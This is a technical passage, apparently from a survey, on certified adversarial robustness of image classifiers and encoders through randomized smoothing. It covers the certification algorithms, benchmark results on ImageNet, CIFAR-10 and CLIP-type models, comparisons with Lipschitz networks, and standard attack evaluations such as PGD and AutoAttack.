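Transforming the vote shares by Φ⁻¹ gives a much larger certified radius when the vote is nearly unanimous. Salman and colleagues also bound the slope of the untransformed share, by about 0.80/σ. Since the gap between two shares can't exceed 1, that bound never certifies a radius above 0.63σ. The sharper slope bound from Step 3, 0.40/σ, raises this limit to 1.25σ. With the transformation, the radius has no such limit, because Φ⁻¹(p) grows without bound as p approaches 1.

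### When is the radius exact?

R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares pA and pB alone. Cohen and colleagues show that for any perturbation longer than R, some base network with the same vote shares gives a smoothed network whose label changes under that perturbation. They construct this base network from the half-spaces in step 2.

For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and the certified radius is exact. If x is a distance d from the decision boundary, a noisy copy stays on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ), so the certified radius is σ × d/σ = d for any σ.

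For other networks, the certified radius can be far smaller than the distance over which the label actually holds. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, the inputs are points on the number line, σ = 1, and the base network returns class B between −0.613 and 0.613 and class A elsewhere. At x = 0, about 54% of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so the smoothed network returns A with a certified radius of 0.1. Moving away from 0 only increases A's share, so no perturbation changes the smoothed network's label. The certificate does not apply to the base network, which returns B at 0.

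### The certification algorithm

The vote shares of a deep network have no usable formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Run the base network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share. This is the share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α, the chosen failure probability.
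4. If the lower bound q is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(q). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the class that won the first batch may have won partly by luck, and counting those votes again would overstate its share.

Step 4 assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, so pB = 1 − q and the general formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(q). Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually do go to one class. When they don't, the algorithm can fail to certify an input that the theorem covers. For example, if the winner has 45% of the votes and eleven rivals have 5% each, the theorem gives a radius of 0.76σ, but the algorithm abstains.

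Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the candidate. The observed share is 0.99, and its lower bound is about 0.98899. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the bound gives 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, about 1.15. Using the observed share directly would give 1.16, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by less than 2%.

In this example, increasing the confidence by lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius by only about 0.01, and taking about 2.4 times as many samples would restore it. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

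The failure probability α applies to each image separately, so a service that certifies a million images at α = 0.001 could issue up to a thousand false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that converts the certified accuracy measured on a test set into a lower bound with a stated confidence. For 500 images at α = 0.001, it converts a measured 49% into a lower bound of 48.2% with 99% confidence. Researchers usually skip the correction because it is so small. The random choice of the 500 images adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

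### Running the smoothed network

A deployed system must also estimate the smoothed network's label for each new input. This takes far fewer votes than a certificate because the system only has to identify the leading class. Cohen and colleagues compare the top two counts with a statistical test and abstain if the lead could be due to chance. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds and gave the right label for 65% of images and an abstention for 12%. With 10,000 copies, accuracy rose to 69% and abstentions fell to 1%.

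An attacker can exploit the abstentions. The theorem guarantees that the right class is still ahead anywhere inside the radius, but near the edge its lead may be too small to detect with a practical number of votes. The remedy is to certify a smaller radius within which the lead stays large enough to detect. By the lemma, the right class's share stays above 60% for perturbations up to σ(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)). In the example above, this radius is about 1.02 instead of 1.15, and 1,000 votes are then almost always enough.

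### Why sampling alone caps the radius

This algorithm certifies only a finite radius even for a constant base network, whose label no perturbation can change. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on the share is α^(1/n), which is below 1. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, so the radius is at most 3.81σ.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius at α = 0.001 |
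|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Beyond the first few thousand samples, taking ten times as many adds little more than half a σ to the certified radius. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes, so the practical way to certify a larger radius is to use more noise.

### Choosing the noise level

More noise raises the cap and increases the radius for any given vote share, but it also obscures the image. Cohen and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet show both effects. The table gives certified accuracy at four radii, except in the clean column, which gives the smoothed network's ordinary accuracy.

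| σ | Sampling cap | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

Every zero is at a radius above the cap, where no image can be certified, however robust the network is. (The paper's summary table lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.50, but the cap rules this out, and the full results in its appendix list it under σ = 1.00.) Papers usually report the best noise level for each radius, so a row of published results often combines results from two or three smoothed networks.

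The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 224×224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a norm of about 194, compared with certified radii of 1 or 2. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4×4 block of pixels reduces a 224×224 image to 56×56 and divides σ by four, so noise with σ = 0.5 on the large image does no more damage than noise with σ = 0.125 on the small one.

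The theorem assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ, although one would like to use less noise on images that need a small radius and more on the others. If σ depends on the input, a perturbation might change it, and the lemma does not cover two smoothed networks with different noise. The certificate still holds if one can also prove that the choice of σ stays constant around x. Dual Randomized Smoothing does this by smoothing the component that picks σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, one for the choice of σ and one for the label, and the failure probabilities add up.

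### Training the base network on noise

The theorem holds for any base network, but a network trained without noise misclassifies most of the noisy images, so its certificates are poor. Cohen and colleagues therefore add noise with the same σ to the training images.

Salman and colleagues go further and train against attacks on the smoothed network. At each step, they search for a perturbed image x + δ that lowers the average probability of the correct class over several noisy copies, then train on noisy copies of that image. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base network without noise, gave noticeably worse certificates. Training against the attack improves the base network's vote shares, but the guarantee still comes from the usual certification algorithm.

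### Removing the noise first

Retraining large pretrained models takes a lot of compute. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids it by placing a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an unchanged classifier. The theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as the base network, so the certificate needs no new proof. If the denoiser works badly, the certificate remains valid, but the vote shares, and therefore the radii, will be small.

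Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, use a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. In training, they learn to recover a clean image x from the mixture

√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the time step increases. Smoothing produces x + σ · noise instead. Multiplying this by √a gives the right mixture as long as

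σ² = (1 − a)/a,

so one finds the time step with a = 1/(1 + σ²) and runs the denoiser there. The same diffusion model therefore serves every noise level.

These diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1. This doubles all distances, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes σ = 1, which gives a = 1/2. Carlini and colleagues halve the certified radius to convert it back to the usual scale. Without this step, every reported radius would be twice its correct size.

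An image generator repeats the denoising step many times. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the computation this takes grows in proportion to the starting time step. Carlini and colleagues run the step only once and use the model's estimate of the clean image. This is hundreds of times faster, and classifiers were also more accurate on the resulting images. Their explanation is that the noisy image already contains all the available information, while each further step adds new noise and makes the denoiser generate false details.

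### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The first guarantee for this kind of smoothing came from Lecuyer and colleagues, whose certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was 16%. Later results are much higher:

| Base network | Year | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise | 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Custom denoiser and ordinary classifier | 2020 | 33% | 14% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT classifier | 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
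| rRCM-B-Deep | 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The jump in 2022 came from better components. Carlini and colleagues used BEiT as their classifier, a large vision transformer with 88.6% accuracy on clean images, pretrained on extra data. The advantage disappears at large radii, and at radius 3.0 their certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

Part of that shortfall may come from sampling 10,000 noisy copies, where earlier work used 100,000. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3 allows only three dissenting votes in 10,000 (0.03%), but about 100 in 100,000 (0.1%).

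Lei, Berner and colleagues introduced the 2025 model in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They wanted to keep the benefits of diffusion without a separate denoiser. They first train an encoder to give similar features to two versions of an image with slightly different amounts of the same noise, and different features to versions of other images. Linking each noise level to the next brings the features of very noisy images close to those of clean ones. They then fine-tune the encoder with class labels, separately for each σ. The finished network classifies a noisy image in a single pass.

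Lei and colleagues report that their method beats diffusion denoising at every radius, by 5.3 points on average. However, they compared it against their rerun of the diffusion method with a weaker classifier, which scored 41.4% at radius 1.0 instead of the original 54.3%. Compared with the original figures, their method is behind at radii 0.5 and 1.0 and ahead at 2.0. The difference at 1.0 could be due to chance, because the two teams tested only 1,000 and 500 images.

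The new model's gain in speed is clearer. On one graphics processor, a certificate from 10,000 noisy copies took 3 minutes 52 seconds with the diffusion method and 6 seconds with a smaller version of the new model. This smaller version certified 45.2% of images at radius 1.0. For most purposes 10,000 copies are enough, because using 100,000 increased the smaller version's time to 53 seconds and added only 0.4 percentage points at radius 1.0 and 1 point at radius 2.0.

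### Smoothing compared with Lipschitz networks

At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, results exist for both smoothed and 1-Lipschitz networks:

| Model | Certified | Clean | Parameters | Passes per certificate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise | 37% | 57% | 25 million | 100,000 | probabilistic |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | 54.3% | 77.1% | 857 million | 10,000 | probabilistic |
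| rRCM-B-Deep | 51.2% | – | 177 million | 100,000 | probabilistic |
| LipNeXt | 22.4% | 41.0% | 2 billion | 1 | deterministic |

Smoothing achieves much higher accuracy than 1-Lipschitz networks. Extra training data helps the diffusion method but doesn't explain the whole gap, since the 2019 ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet alone and its certified accuracy is still 15 points higher than that of the much larger LipNeXt. Smoothing can use any base network, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network has to satisfy its constraint in every layer.

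The lead is at least as large at the smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), the usual choice for Lipschitz networks. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that radius is 41.2%. The diffusion method's is at least 71.1%, because it certifies 71.1% at radius 0.5 and a certificate for a larger radius also covers every smaller one.

On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are closer. Carlini and colleagues certify 79.3% at radius 0.25 after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, and 65.5% at radius 0.5. The best LipNeXt certifies 81.7% at 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. Smoothing is clearly better at the larger radii, but these figures don't show which is better at 0.14.

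Lipschitz networks take much less computation to certify, since they need only one pass. Even the 6-second version of smoothing would need about 69 days on one processor for a million images. Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 took 110 seconds per image, so certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would have taken about two months. *LipNeXt* points out that most evaluations of smoothing have used at most 1,000 images because certification takes so long.

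The same paper argues that a false-certificate rate of even 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The second claim is weak, since the worked example above needs only 2.4 times as many samples to make the failure probability a thousand times smaller. But no number of samples brings the probability to zero, so an application that requires certainty can't use this algorithm. Brau and colleagues raise the practical problem that the smoothed network is not an explicit function one can simply evaluate. So a Lipschitz network, despite its lower accuracy, is better for a system that needs an exact, repeatable answer from a single pass.

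## How can smoothing certify a feature vector instead of a label?

A smoothed classifier counts votes, but two noisy copies of an image almost never give identical feature vectors, so an encoder needs another way to combine its outputs. The simplest is to average them. For a base encoder f, the smoothed encoder is

g(x) = the average of f(x + η), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The feature vectors need a maximum length, because otherwise a few very large outputs could move the average arbitrarily far. Encoders used for search usually scale every feature vector to length 1, and the bounds on g below assume that length.

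### How far can the average move?

*RetrievalGuard* proves that a perturbation of size ε moves g by at most

2 · erf(ε/(2√2σ)) = 2(2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1),

where erf is the error function. The idea is to look for the encoder whose average moves furthest:

1. Choose any direction w of length 1 and measure the movement along it. The component of f along w always lies between −1 and 1.
2. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two clouds of the same shape, with centres ε apart. Copies of x are more common on one side of the plane halfway between the centres, and copies of x + δ are more common on the other.
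3. The two averages therefore differ most if the component is 1 on x's side of the plane and −1 on the other side.
4. A share Φ(ε/(2σ)) of x's copies falls on x's side, so the average component at x is 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1. At x + δ it is the same number with a minus sign, and the difference is the bound.

The argument works for every direction w, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of features. For σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, Φ(0.25) is 0.599 and the bound is about 0.39, while two vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart.

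The bound is exact for an encoder with a single feature that is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. But it depends only on ε and σ, not on how stable the encoder is at the given input. The bound is also 0.39 for a constant encoder, whose average output never changes.

*RetrievalGuard* uses the bound to certify image search. Let d again be the distance to the nearest stored item with a wrong label minus the distance to the nearest with the right one, now measured with smoothed features. The top result keeps its label as long as g moves by less than d/2, which gives a certified radius of

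2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + d/8).

Since d cannot exceed 2, the radius cannot exceed 1.35σ, even for a perfectly stable encoder.

The average also has to be estimated from samples, and the sampling error matters more here than it does for votes. With 128 features, 100,000 noisy copies and 99% confidence, *RetrievalGuard* allows for an error of 0.017 in each averaged vector. It subtracts four times this error from d, because d depends on two distances, each between two estimated vectors. For σ = 1 and d = 0.4, this lowers the radius from 0.25 to 0.21. In tests on product photographs, sampling error removed the certificate from about 4% of correct results with 100,000 copies and from 14% with 10,000. The error depends on the number of features only through a logarithm, so a hundred times as many features would increase the error by about a fifth.

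### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the average with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. A few extreme outputs cannot move this centre far, so the features no longer need a maximum length.

Suppose a ball of radius R around the centre for x contains more than half of the noisy outputs at every input within ε of x. At any such input x + δ, the smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs has a radius of at most R. The two balls must overlap, because their shares of the outputs at x + δ add up to more than 1. Their centres are therefore at most 2R apart.

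The smoothing lemma gives the R that this requires. A perturbation of size ε can lower a share p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), so the ball must contain slightly more than Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs at x. Φ(ε/σ) is 69% for ε = 0.5σ, 84% for ε = σ and 98% for ε = 2σ.

Finding the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete for general distances, so Kumar and Goldstein instead return the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. Any two outputs in the smallest ball, of radius r, are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any one of them contains them all. This approximation weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. Allowing for sampling error also raises the required share, from 97.7% to about 99.95% in their face-detection experiment at ε = 2σ with 10,000 samples. At a slightly larger perturbation, the required share would exceed 100% and the method would give no certificate.

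Unlike the global bound, R depends on how the encoder behaves at x, and a constant encoder gets a certificate of 0. If 75% of the noisy features lie within 0.05 of the centre, the certificate at ε = 0.5σ is about 0.15 instead of 0.39.

But center smoothing can do much worse than averaging. Suppose the noise scatters the features in many independent directions, so that any two noisy features are about 0.6 apart. Then R is about 0.6 and the certificate is 1.8, close to the largest distance possible. The bound for the average is still 0.39, because averaging cancels random errors that remain in each individual output.

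The proof uses little more than the triangle inequality, so the method works for many kinds of output. Kumar and Goldstein certified the boxes that a face detector draws. At ε = 2σ, for perturbations up to 0.5, the median certificate guaranteed an overlap of at least 80% between the boxes for the clean and perturbed photographs (their shared area divided by the total area they cover). Each example took one to three minutes.

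Cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2, which weakens the guarantee to 10R. For features of length 1, certifying Euclidean distance and converting to cosine distance works slightly better. Cosine distance is then half the squared Euclidean distance, so the factor of 3 in the Euclidean guarantee becomes 9.

### Classifying by the nearest prototype

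Few-shot classification assigns images to classes with only a few labelled examples. A common method averages the features of each class's examples into a prototype and picks the prototype closest to the new image's features. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) certify this decision for smoothed features g(x). They prove that g has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, regardless of the number of features. They divide the distance from g(x) to the decision boundary by this constant to get the certified radius.

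If c₁ is the closest prototype and c₂ a rival, the distance to the boundary between them is

(‖c₂ − g(x)‖² − ‖c₁ − g(x)‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖).

For example, on a line with prototypes at 0 and 0.5 and g(x) at 0.1, the formula gives (0.16 − 0.01)/1 = 0.15, which is the distance from g(x) to the midpoint at 0.25. The preprint squares the norm in the denominator, although its own proof leads to the version above. Here the squared version gives 0.30, which would make the certified radius twice as large as it should be. When the prototypes are more than 1 apart, the mistake makes the radius too small.

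Even with the right formula, the certificate can be unsound because Pautov and colleagues check only the second-closest prototype. Another prototype's boundary with the closest one may be nearer to g(x). Suppose g(x) is at 0 and the prototypes are at 0.1, 0.2 and −0.21. The boundary between the prototypes at 0.1 and 0.2 is 0.15 from g(x), but the boundary between those at 0.1 and −0.21 is only 0.055 away. A sound certificate computes the distance to the closest prototype's boundary with every other prototype and takes the smallest.

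The certificate needs the distance from the average feature, g(x), to a prototype. Averaging the distances from individual noisy features to the prototype generally gives a larger value. Pautov and colleagues instead draw two independent batches of noisy copies, subtract the prototype from each batch's average feature, and take the dot product of the two results. The expected value of this product is exactly the squared distance from g(x) to the prototype. Most images needed fewer than 10,000 copies, but even with up to 500,000 per image, the method failed to identify the closest prototype for between 1.2% and 3.8% of images, depending on the dataset and confidence level.

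Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, enlarge the radius by using the smoothing lemma instead of a fixed Lipschitz constant. Their system identifies a speaker by comparing the features of a recording with one stored vector of length 1 per enrolled person. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two closest, and define

ϕ = 1/2 + g(x)·(c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖).

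This is a quantity between 0 and 1 averaged over the noise, and the average is above 1/2 exactly when c₁ is closer than c₂. The lemma therefore certifies that c₁ stays closer than c₂ for perturbations up to σΦ⁻¹(ϕ). The next table compares the two certificates, using the corrected distance formula.

| Distance from g(x) to the boundary | Radius from the Lipschitz constant (Pautov and colleagues) | Radius from the lemma (Korzh and colleagues) |
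|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125σ | 0.126σ |
| 0.5 | 0.63σ | 0.67σ |
| 0.9 | 1.13σ | 1.64σ |

The lemma helps a lot only when the noise barely affects the features and the classes are far apart. Korzh and colleagues report a marginal improvement in all their experiments. They computed the older method's radii from the formula with the squared norm, so even this comparison is not quite fair. Their certificate also uses only the two closest stored vectors, so it has the same soundness problem, which can be fixed in the same way.

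The confidence level in these experiments is much lower than it appears. Each interval has a failure probability of α = 0.001, but the method needs one interval for every enrolled speaker and one for ϕ. By the paper's formula, 1,118 speakers give a total failure probability of up to 1 − 0.999¹¹¹⁹, or 67%. The actual rate is probably far lower, because the intervals are wide. Lowering α to about one in a million would reduce the total to 0.1% and require only about twice as many samples.

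With σ = 0.01, the certified radii for a three-second recording are only a few thousandths. A perturbation of norm 0.004, spread evenly over the recording's 48,000 samples, changes each by about 0.00002, which is less than one step of 16-bit audio if the waveform runs from −1 to 1.

### Feature-Space Smoothing

The certificates for prototypes apply to one decision at a time. Xia and colleagues certify the feature itself, by applying the lemma to the cosine between noisy and clean features. Their Gaussian robustness score is

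S(x) = ½(1 + the average of cos(f(x + η), f(x))).

It equals 1 if noise never turns the feature vector. Their theorem states that if ε/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(S), every perturbation δ of size up to ε satisfies

cos(g(x + δ), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.

The proof is short:

1. Fix the clean feature z = f(x). For any input t, let s(t) = ½(1 + f(t)·z). Both vectors have length 1, so s(t) lies between 0 and 1.
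2. Averaging s over the noise around x gives S. Averaging it around x + δ gives ½(1 + g(x + δ)·z), because averaging the dot products with a fixed vector is the same as taking the dot product with the average.
3. By the lemma, the average around x + δ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ). Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives a lower bound on g(x + δ)·z.
4. The cosine is g(x + δ)·z divided by the length of g(x + δ). That length is at most 1, and the condition on ε makes the bound positive, so the division cannot bring the cosine below it.

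If S = 0.95 (an average cosine of 0.90), σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, then Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) = Φ(1.645 − 0.5) = 0.874. The cosine therefore stays above about 0.75, an angle of less than 42 degrees. The global bound guarantees only 0.90 − 0.39 = 0.51. The cosine stays at 0.5 or more for perturbations up to σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)) = 0.5 × (1.645 − 0.674), or about 0.49.

The theorem compares a smoothed perturbed feature with an unsmoothed clean one. Even with no perturbation, the bound in this example is 0.90 instead of 1, because smoothing alone may change the feature's direction. A system that smooths every input needs a comparison between two smoothed features. The same proof provides one because it works for any fixed unit vector z. Setting z to g(x)/‖g(x)‖ replaces S with ½(1 + ‖g(x)‖), which is never smaller than S. In the example, the cosine between the two smoothed features is therefore also at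 least 0.75.

### From features to the top search result

Xia and colleagues turn the cosine bound into a certificate for retrieval, where the system picks the caption whose feature vector has the highest cosine with the image's. Let the clean image have cosine a_y with the winning caption and a_k with a rival, and let the two captions have cosine ρ with each other. The image vectors equally similar to both captions form a plane through the origin, perpendicular to the difference between the caption vectors. The sine of the angle from the clean feature to this plane is (a_y − a_k)/√(2(1 − ρ)), so the highest cosine between the clean feature and any vector in the plane is

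γ = √(1 − (a_y − a_k)²/(2(1 − ρ))).

The winner stays ahead of this rival as long as the perturbed feature's cosine with the clean one is above γ. Taking the largest γ over all rivals gives the certified radius

σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)).

With a_y = 0.8, a_k = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, γ is 0.86. The earlier values of S and σ then give a radius of 0.08. If the captions are more alike, with a_y = 0.30, a_k = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, γ rises to 0.997. A certificate then requires S above 0.998, so S = 0.95 is too low.

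Going through the cosine can give a much smaller radius than necessary, because it guards against movement in every direction, including those that do not favour the rival. One could instead apply Korzh and colleagues' ϕ to each pair of captions. If smoothing shortens the feature to length 0.9 without changing its direction, the radii in the two examples become 0.30 and 0.045. Both methods are valid, so a system can compute both radii and use the larger one.

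### Results for CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP

Pretrained encoders score low because their training did not include Gaussian noise. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and add two small networks. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans the image first, and a mapper then corrects the features. Both learn to bring the features of noisy images close to those of clean images, and the mapper's loss also penalises changing the features of clean images.

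The proof still holds with both networks in place if one rescales each noisy feature to length 1 after the mapper and before averaging. The paper's formula for the combined encoder omits this step, and the paper states the extension without proving it.

The next table gives results for 2,500 ImageNet validation images from 50 classes. An image counts as certified if its cosine bound is above 0.5. The first figure in each pair is for the encoder alone, and the second is for the encoder with both networks added.

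| Encoder | σ | Mean radius | Certified at ε = 0.25 | Certified at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.25 | 0.118 / 0.267 | 0.1% / 63.0% | 0% / 0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | 0.130 / 0.304 | 2.0% / 81.6% | 0% / 0% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.25 | 0.068 / 0.248 | 0.0% / 53.4% | 0% / 0% |
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.101 / 0.455 | 2.6% / 94.3% | 0% / 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.50 | 0.134 / 0.514 | 5.6% / 98.1% | 0% / 56.4% |
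| EVA-CLIP | 0.50 | 0.009 / 0.363 | 0.1% / 74.0% | 0% / 22.0% |

These are standard vision transformers, for which multiplying layer norms gives no useful bound. Smoothing alone certifies at most 5.6% of images at ε = 0.25. The added networks account for 56% to 98% of the mean radius, depending on the encoder and σ. For CLIP at σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.101 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.62 between noisy and clean features, and a radius of 0.455 to one of about 0.89. The added networks were trained on images from the same 50 classes, so the results may be worse for other kinds of image.

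Xia and colleagues also trained a one-layer classifier on the features and certified its labels at σ = 0.5. At ε = 0.5, certified accuracy with both networks was 72.6% for CLIP, 81.3% for SigLIP 2 and 71.3% for EVA-CLIP. Ordinary randomised smoothing of the same models gave 73.3%, 80.9% and 71.0%. The labels have larger certified radii than the features because a feature can move a long way without crossing a class boundary. The task has 50 classes instead of 1,000, so it is much easier than the ImageNet benchmark in the previous section.

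Certifying captions is harder. On MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs, CLIP with the added networks ranks a correct caption first for 56.1% of images, but at σ = 0.125 only 16.8% have a certificate at ε = 0.25. For SigLIP 2 the figures are 67.7% and 29.2%. Many captions in the set describe similar scenes, so the gaps between them are small. Raising the noise to σ = 0.5 reduces the certified shares to 4.4% for CLIP and 10.5% for SigLIP 2.

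### Do the scores allow for sampling error?

Xia and colleagues estimate each score from 10,000 noisy copies. They describe a lower confidence limit for the randomised smoothing baseline, but for their own method they say only that the radius comes from the score. The classification results suggest they used the estimate directly. If all 10,000 copies agreed, the highest valid lower limit on S at 99.9% confidence would be 0.9993. For 50 class vectors spread as far apart as possible, this gives a radius of at most about 1.08 at σ = 0.5, which is below the reported mean of 1.14 for SigLIP 2.

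The published radii are therefore best read as estimates rather than certificates with a stated confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, would lower a score of 0.95 to 0.931 at the same confidence. In the worked example, this reduces the radius for a cosine of 0.5 from 0.49 to 0.41, and the cosine bound at ε = 0.25 from 0.75 to 0.68. With 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5, the inequality also can't certify any feature radius above about 0.70, though a bound that uses the spread of the sampled cosines could allow larger radii. With 100,000 copies, the radius in the example rises to 0.46.

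A deployed encoder must also estimate g(x) from samples. For multimodal language models, Xia and colleagues average only eight noisy copies to save time. At an average cosine of 0.90, an eight-copy average typically lies about 0.15 from the exact g(x), and the theorem doesn't cover that difference. It also doesn't cover the text the language model generates from the features, which Xia and colleagues test only with attacks.

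## What can a finite set of perturbation tests establish?

Perturbing some images and measuring how far the features move is much easier than proving a bound. A finite set of such tests can prove that an encoder is fragile, but not that it is stable.

If two inputs u and v give ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖ = 8, then L is at least 8, because no pair's ratio can exceed L. If a perturbation of norm 0.12 moves the features beyond the tolerance, the true radius is at most 0.12. Further tests can only raise the lower bound on L and reduce the upper bound on the radius. A certificate needs an upper bound on L or a lower bound on the radius, and a finite set of tests can't provide either.

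The largest ratio measured over a finite set of inputs is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L, though people sometimes mistake it for L itself. In *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, Bose (2022) compared pairs of CIFAR-10 test images and found a largest ratio of 19.28 for a convolutional network whose product bound was 727. Bose calls 19.28 the actual Lipschitz constant because the maximum stopped rising as the number of images grew, but the result shows only that L is at least 19.28. Two different photographs are usually far apart, so comparing them can miss a steep slope close to either one.

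### From random noise to optimised attacks

The weakest check adds random noise to an image. A stronger one computes the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, at the image. Power iteration is safe for estimating this norm because an underestimate is still a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L.

Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, add the condition that the software must return a genuine slope, which it may not do at the kink of a ReLU. For example, x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is zero everywhere, but software that takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0 computes a slope of 1 at x = 0. However, randomly drawn inputs almost never land exactly on a kink.

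A Jacobian describes only the immediate surroundings of one input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the whole perturbation ball. To attack an encoder, it maximises the feature distance ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖:

1. Start from a small random δ. At δ = 0 the distance is at its minimum, so there is no useful gradient to follow.
2. Compute the gradient of the squared distance with respect to δ and take a step along it.
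3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε, and clip the pixel values to the valid range.
4. Repeat, and keep the δ that moved the features furthest.

For a linear encoder Wx, the gradient of the squared output change ‖Wδ‖² is 2WᵀWδ. Taking a very large step and then shrinking δ is therefore one step of power iteration, provided no pixel needs clipping. This is why the attack can find the steepest direction in a few steps.

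On a deep network, a badly chosen step size can make PGD overshoot or stall. APGD (Auto-PGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, starts with large steps. When progress slows, it halves the step size and resumes from the best perturbation found so far. Their AutoAttack combines APGD with other attacks.

In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), the classifier's measured accuracy depended on the attack. When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, accuracy was 76.8% after one PGD step, 44.8% after 40 steps and 39.4% under AutoAttack.

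### When gradients are misleading

All these attacks need informative gradients, which some networks do not provide. These networks look robust because the attack's optimiser fails. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this problem obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking. They examined nine published defences without certificates and found that seven relied on it.

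They also list warning signs:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack built on another network does better than a direct one.
- Perturbations of unlimited size do not always succeed.
- Larger perturbations do not succeed more often.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack missed.

The classifier in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* showed none of these signs, but AutoAttack still lowered its accuracy by another 5.4 points after PGD. Passing all five tests therefore does not mean that the attack was strong enough. The last test found no failures among 100,000 random points around each input that PGD had failed to break, but this is weak evidence because random sampling in high dimensions rarely finds failures even when they exist.

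Randomness in the network also makes attacks harder to compute. An attack on a smoothed encoder has to target the average g, because an image that fools the base encoder may not move g much. As in Salman and colleagues' training method, the attacker averages over several noisy copies of the image at each step, but here the attacker averages their features and computes the gradient of the distance between that average and an estimate of g(x). With a single noisy copy per step, the gradient may be mostly noise.

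Sampling error also affects the final measurement. If each estimated average may be off by up to 0.017, as in the retrieval example of the previous section, a measured movement of 0.10 means the true movement is at least 0.10 − 2 × 0.017 = 0.066. Without this correction, the ratio is not a valid lower bound.

### Why random directions miss the steepest slope

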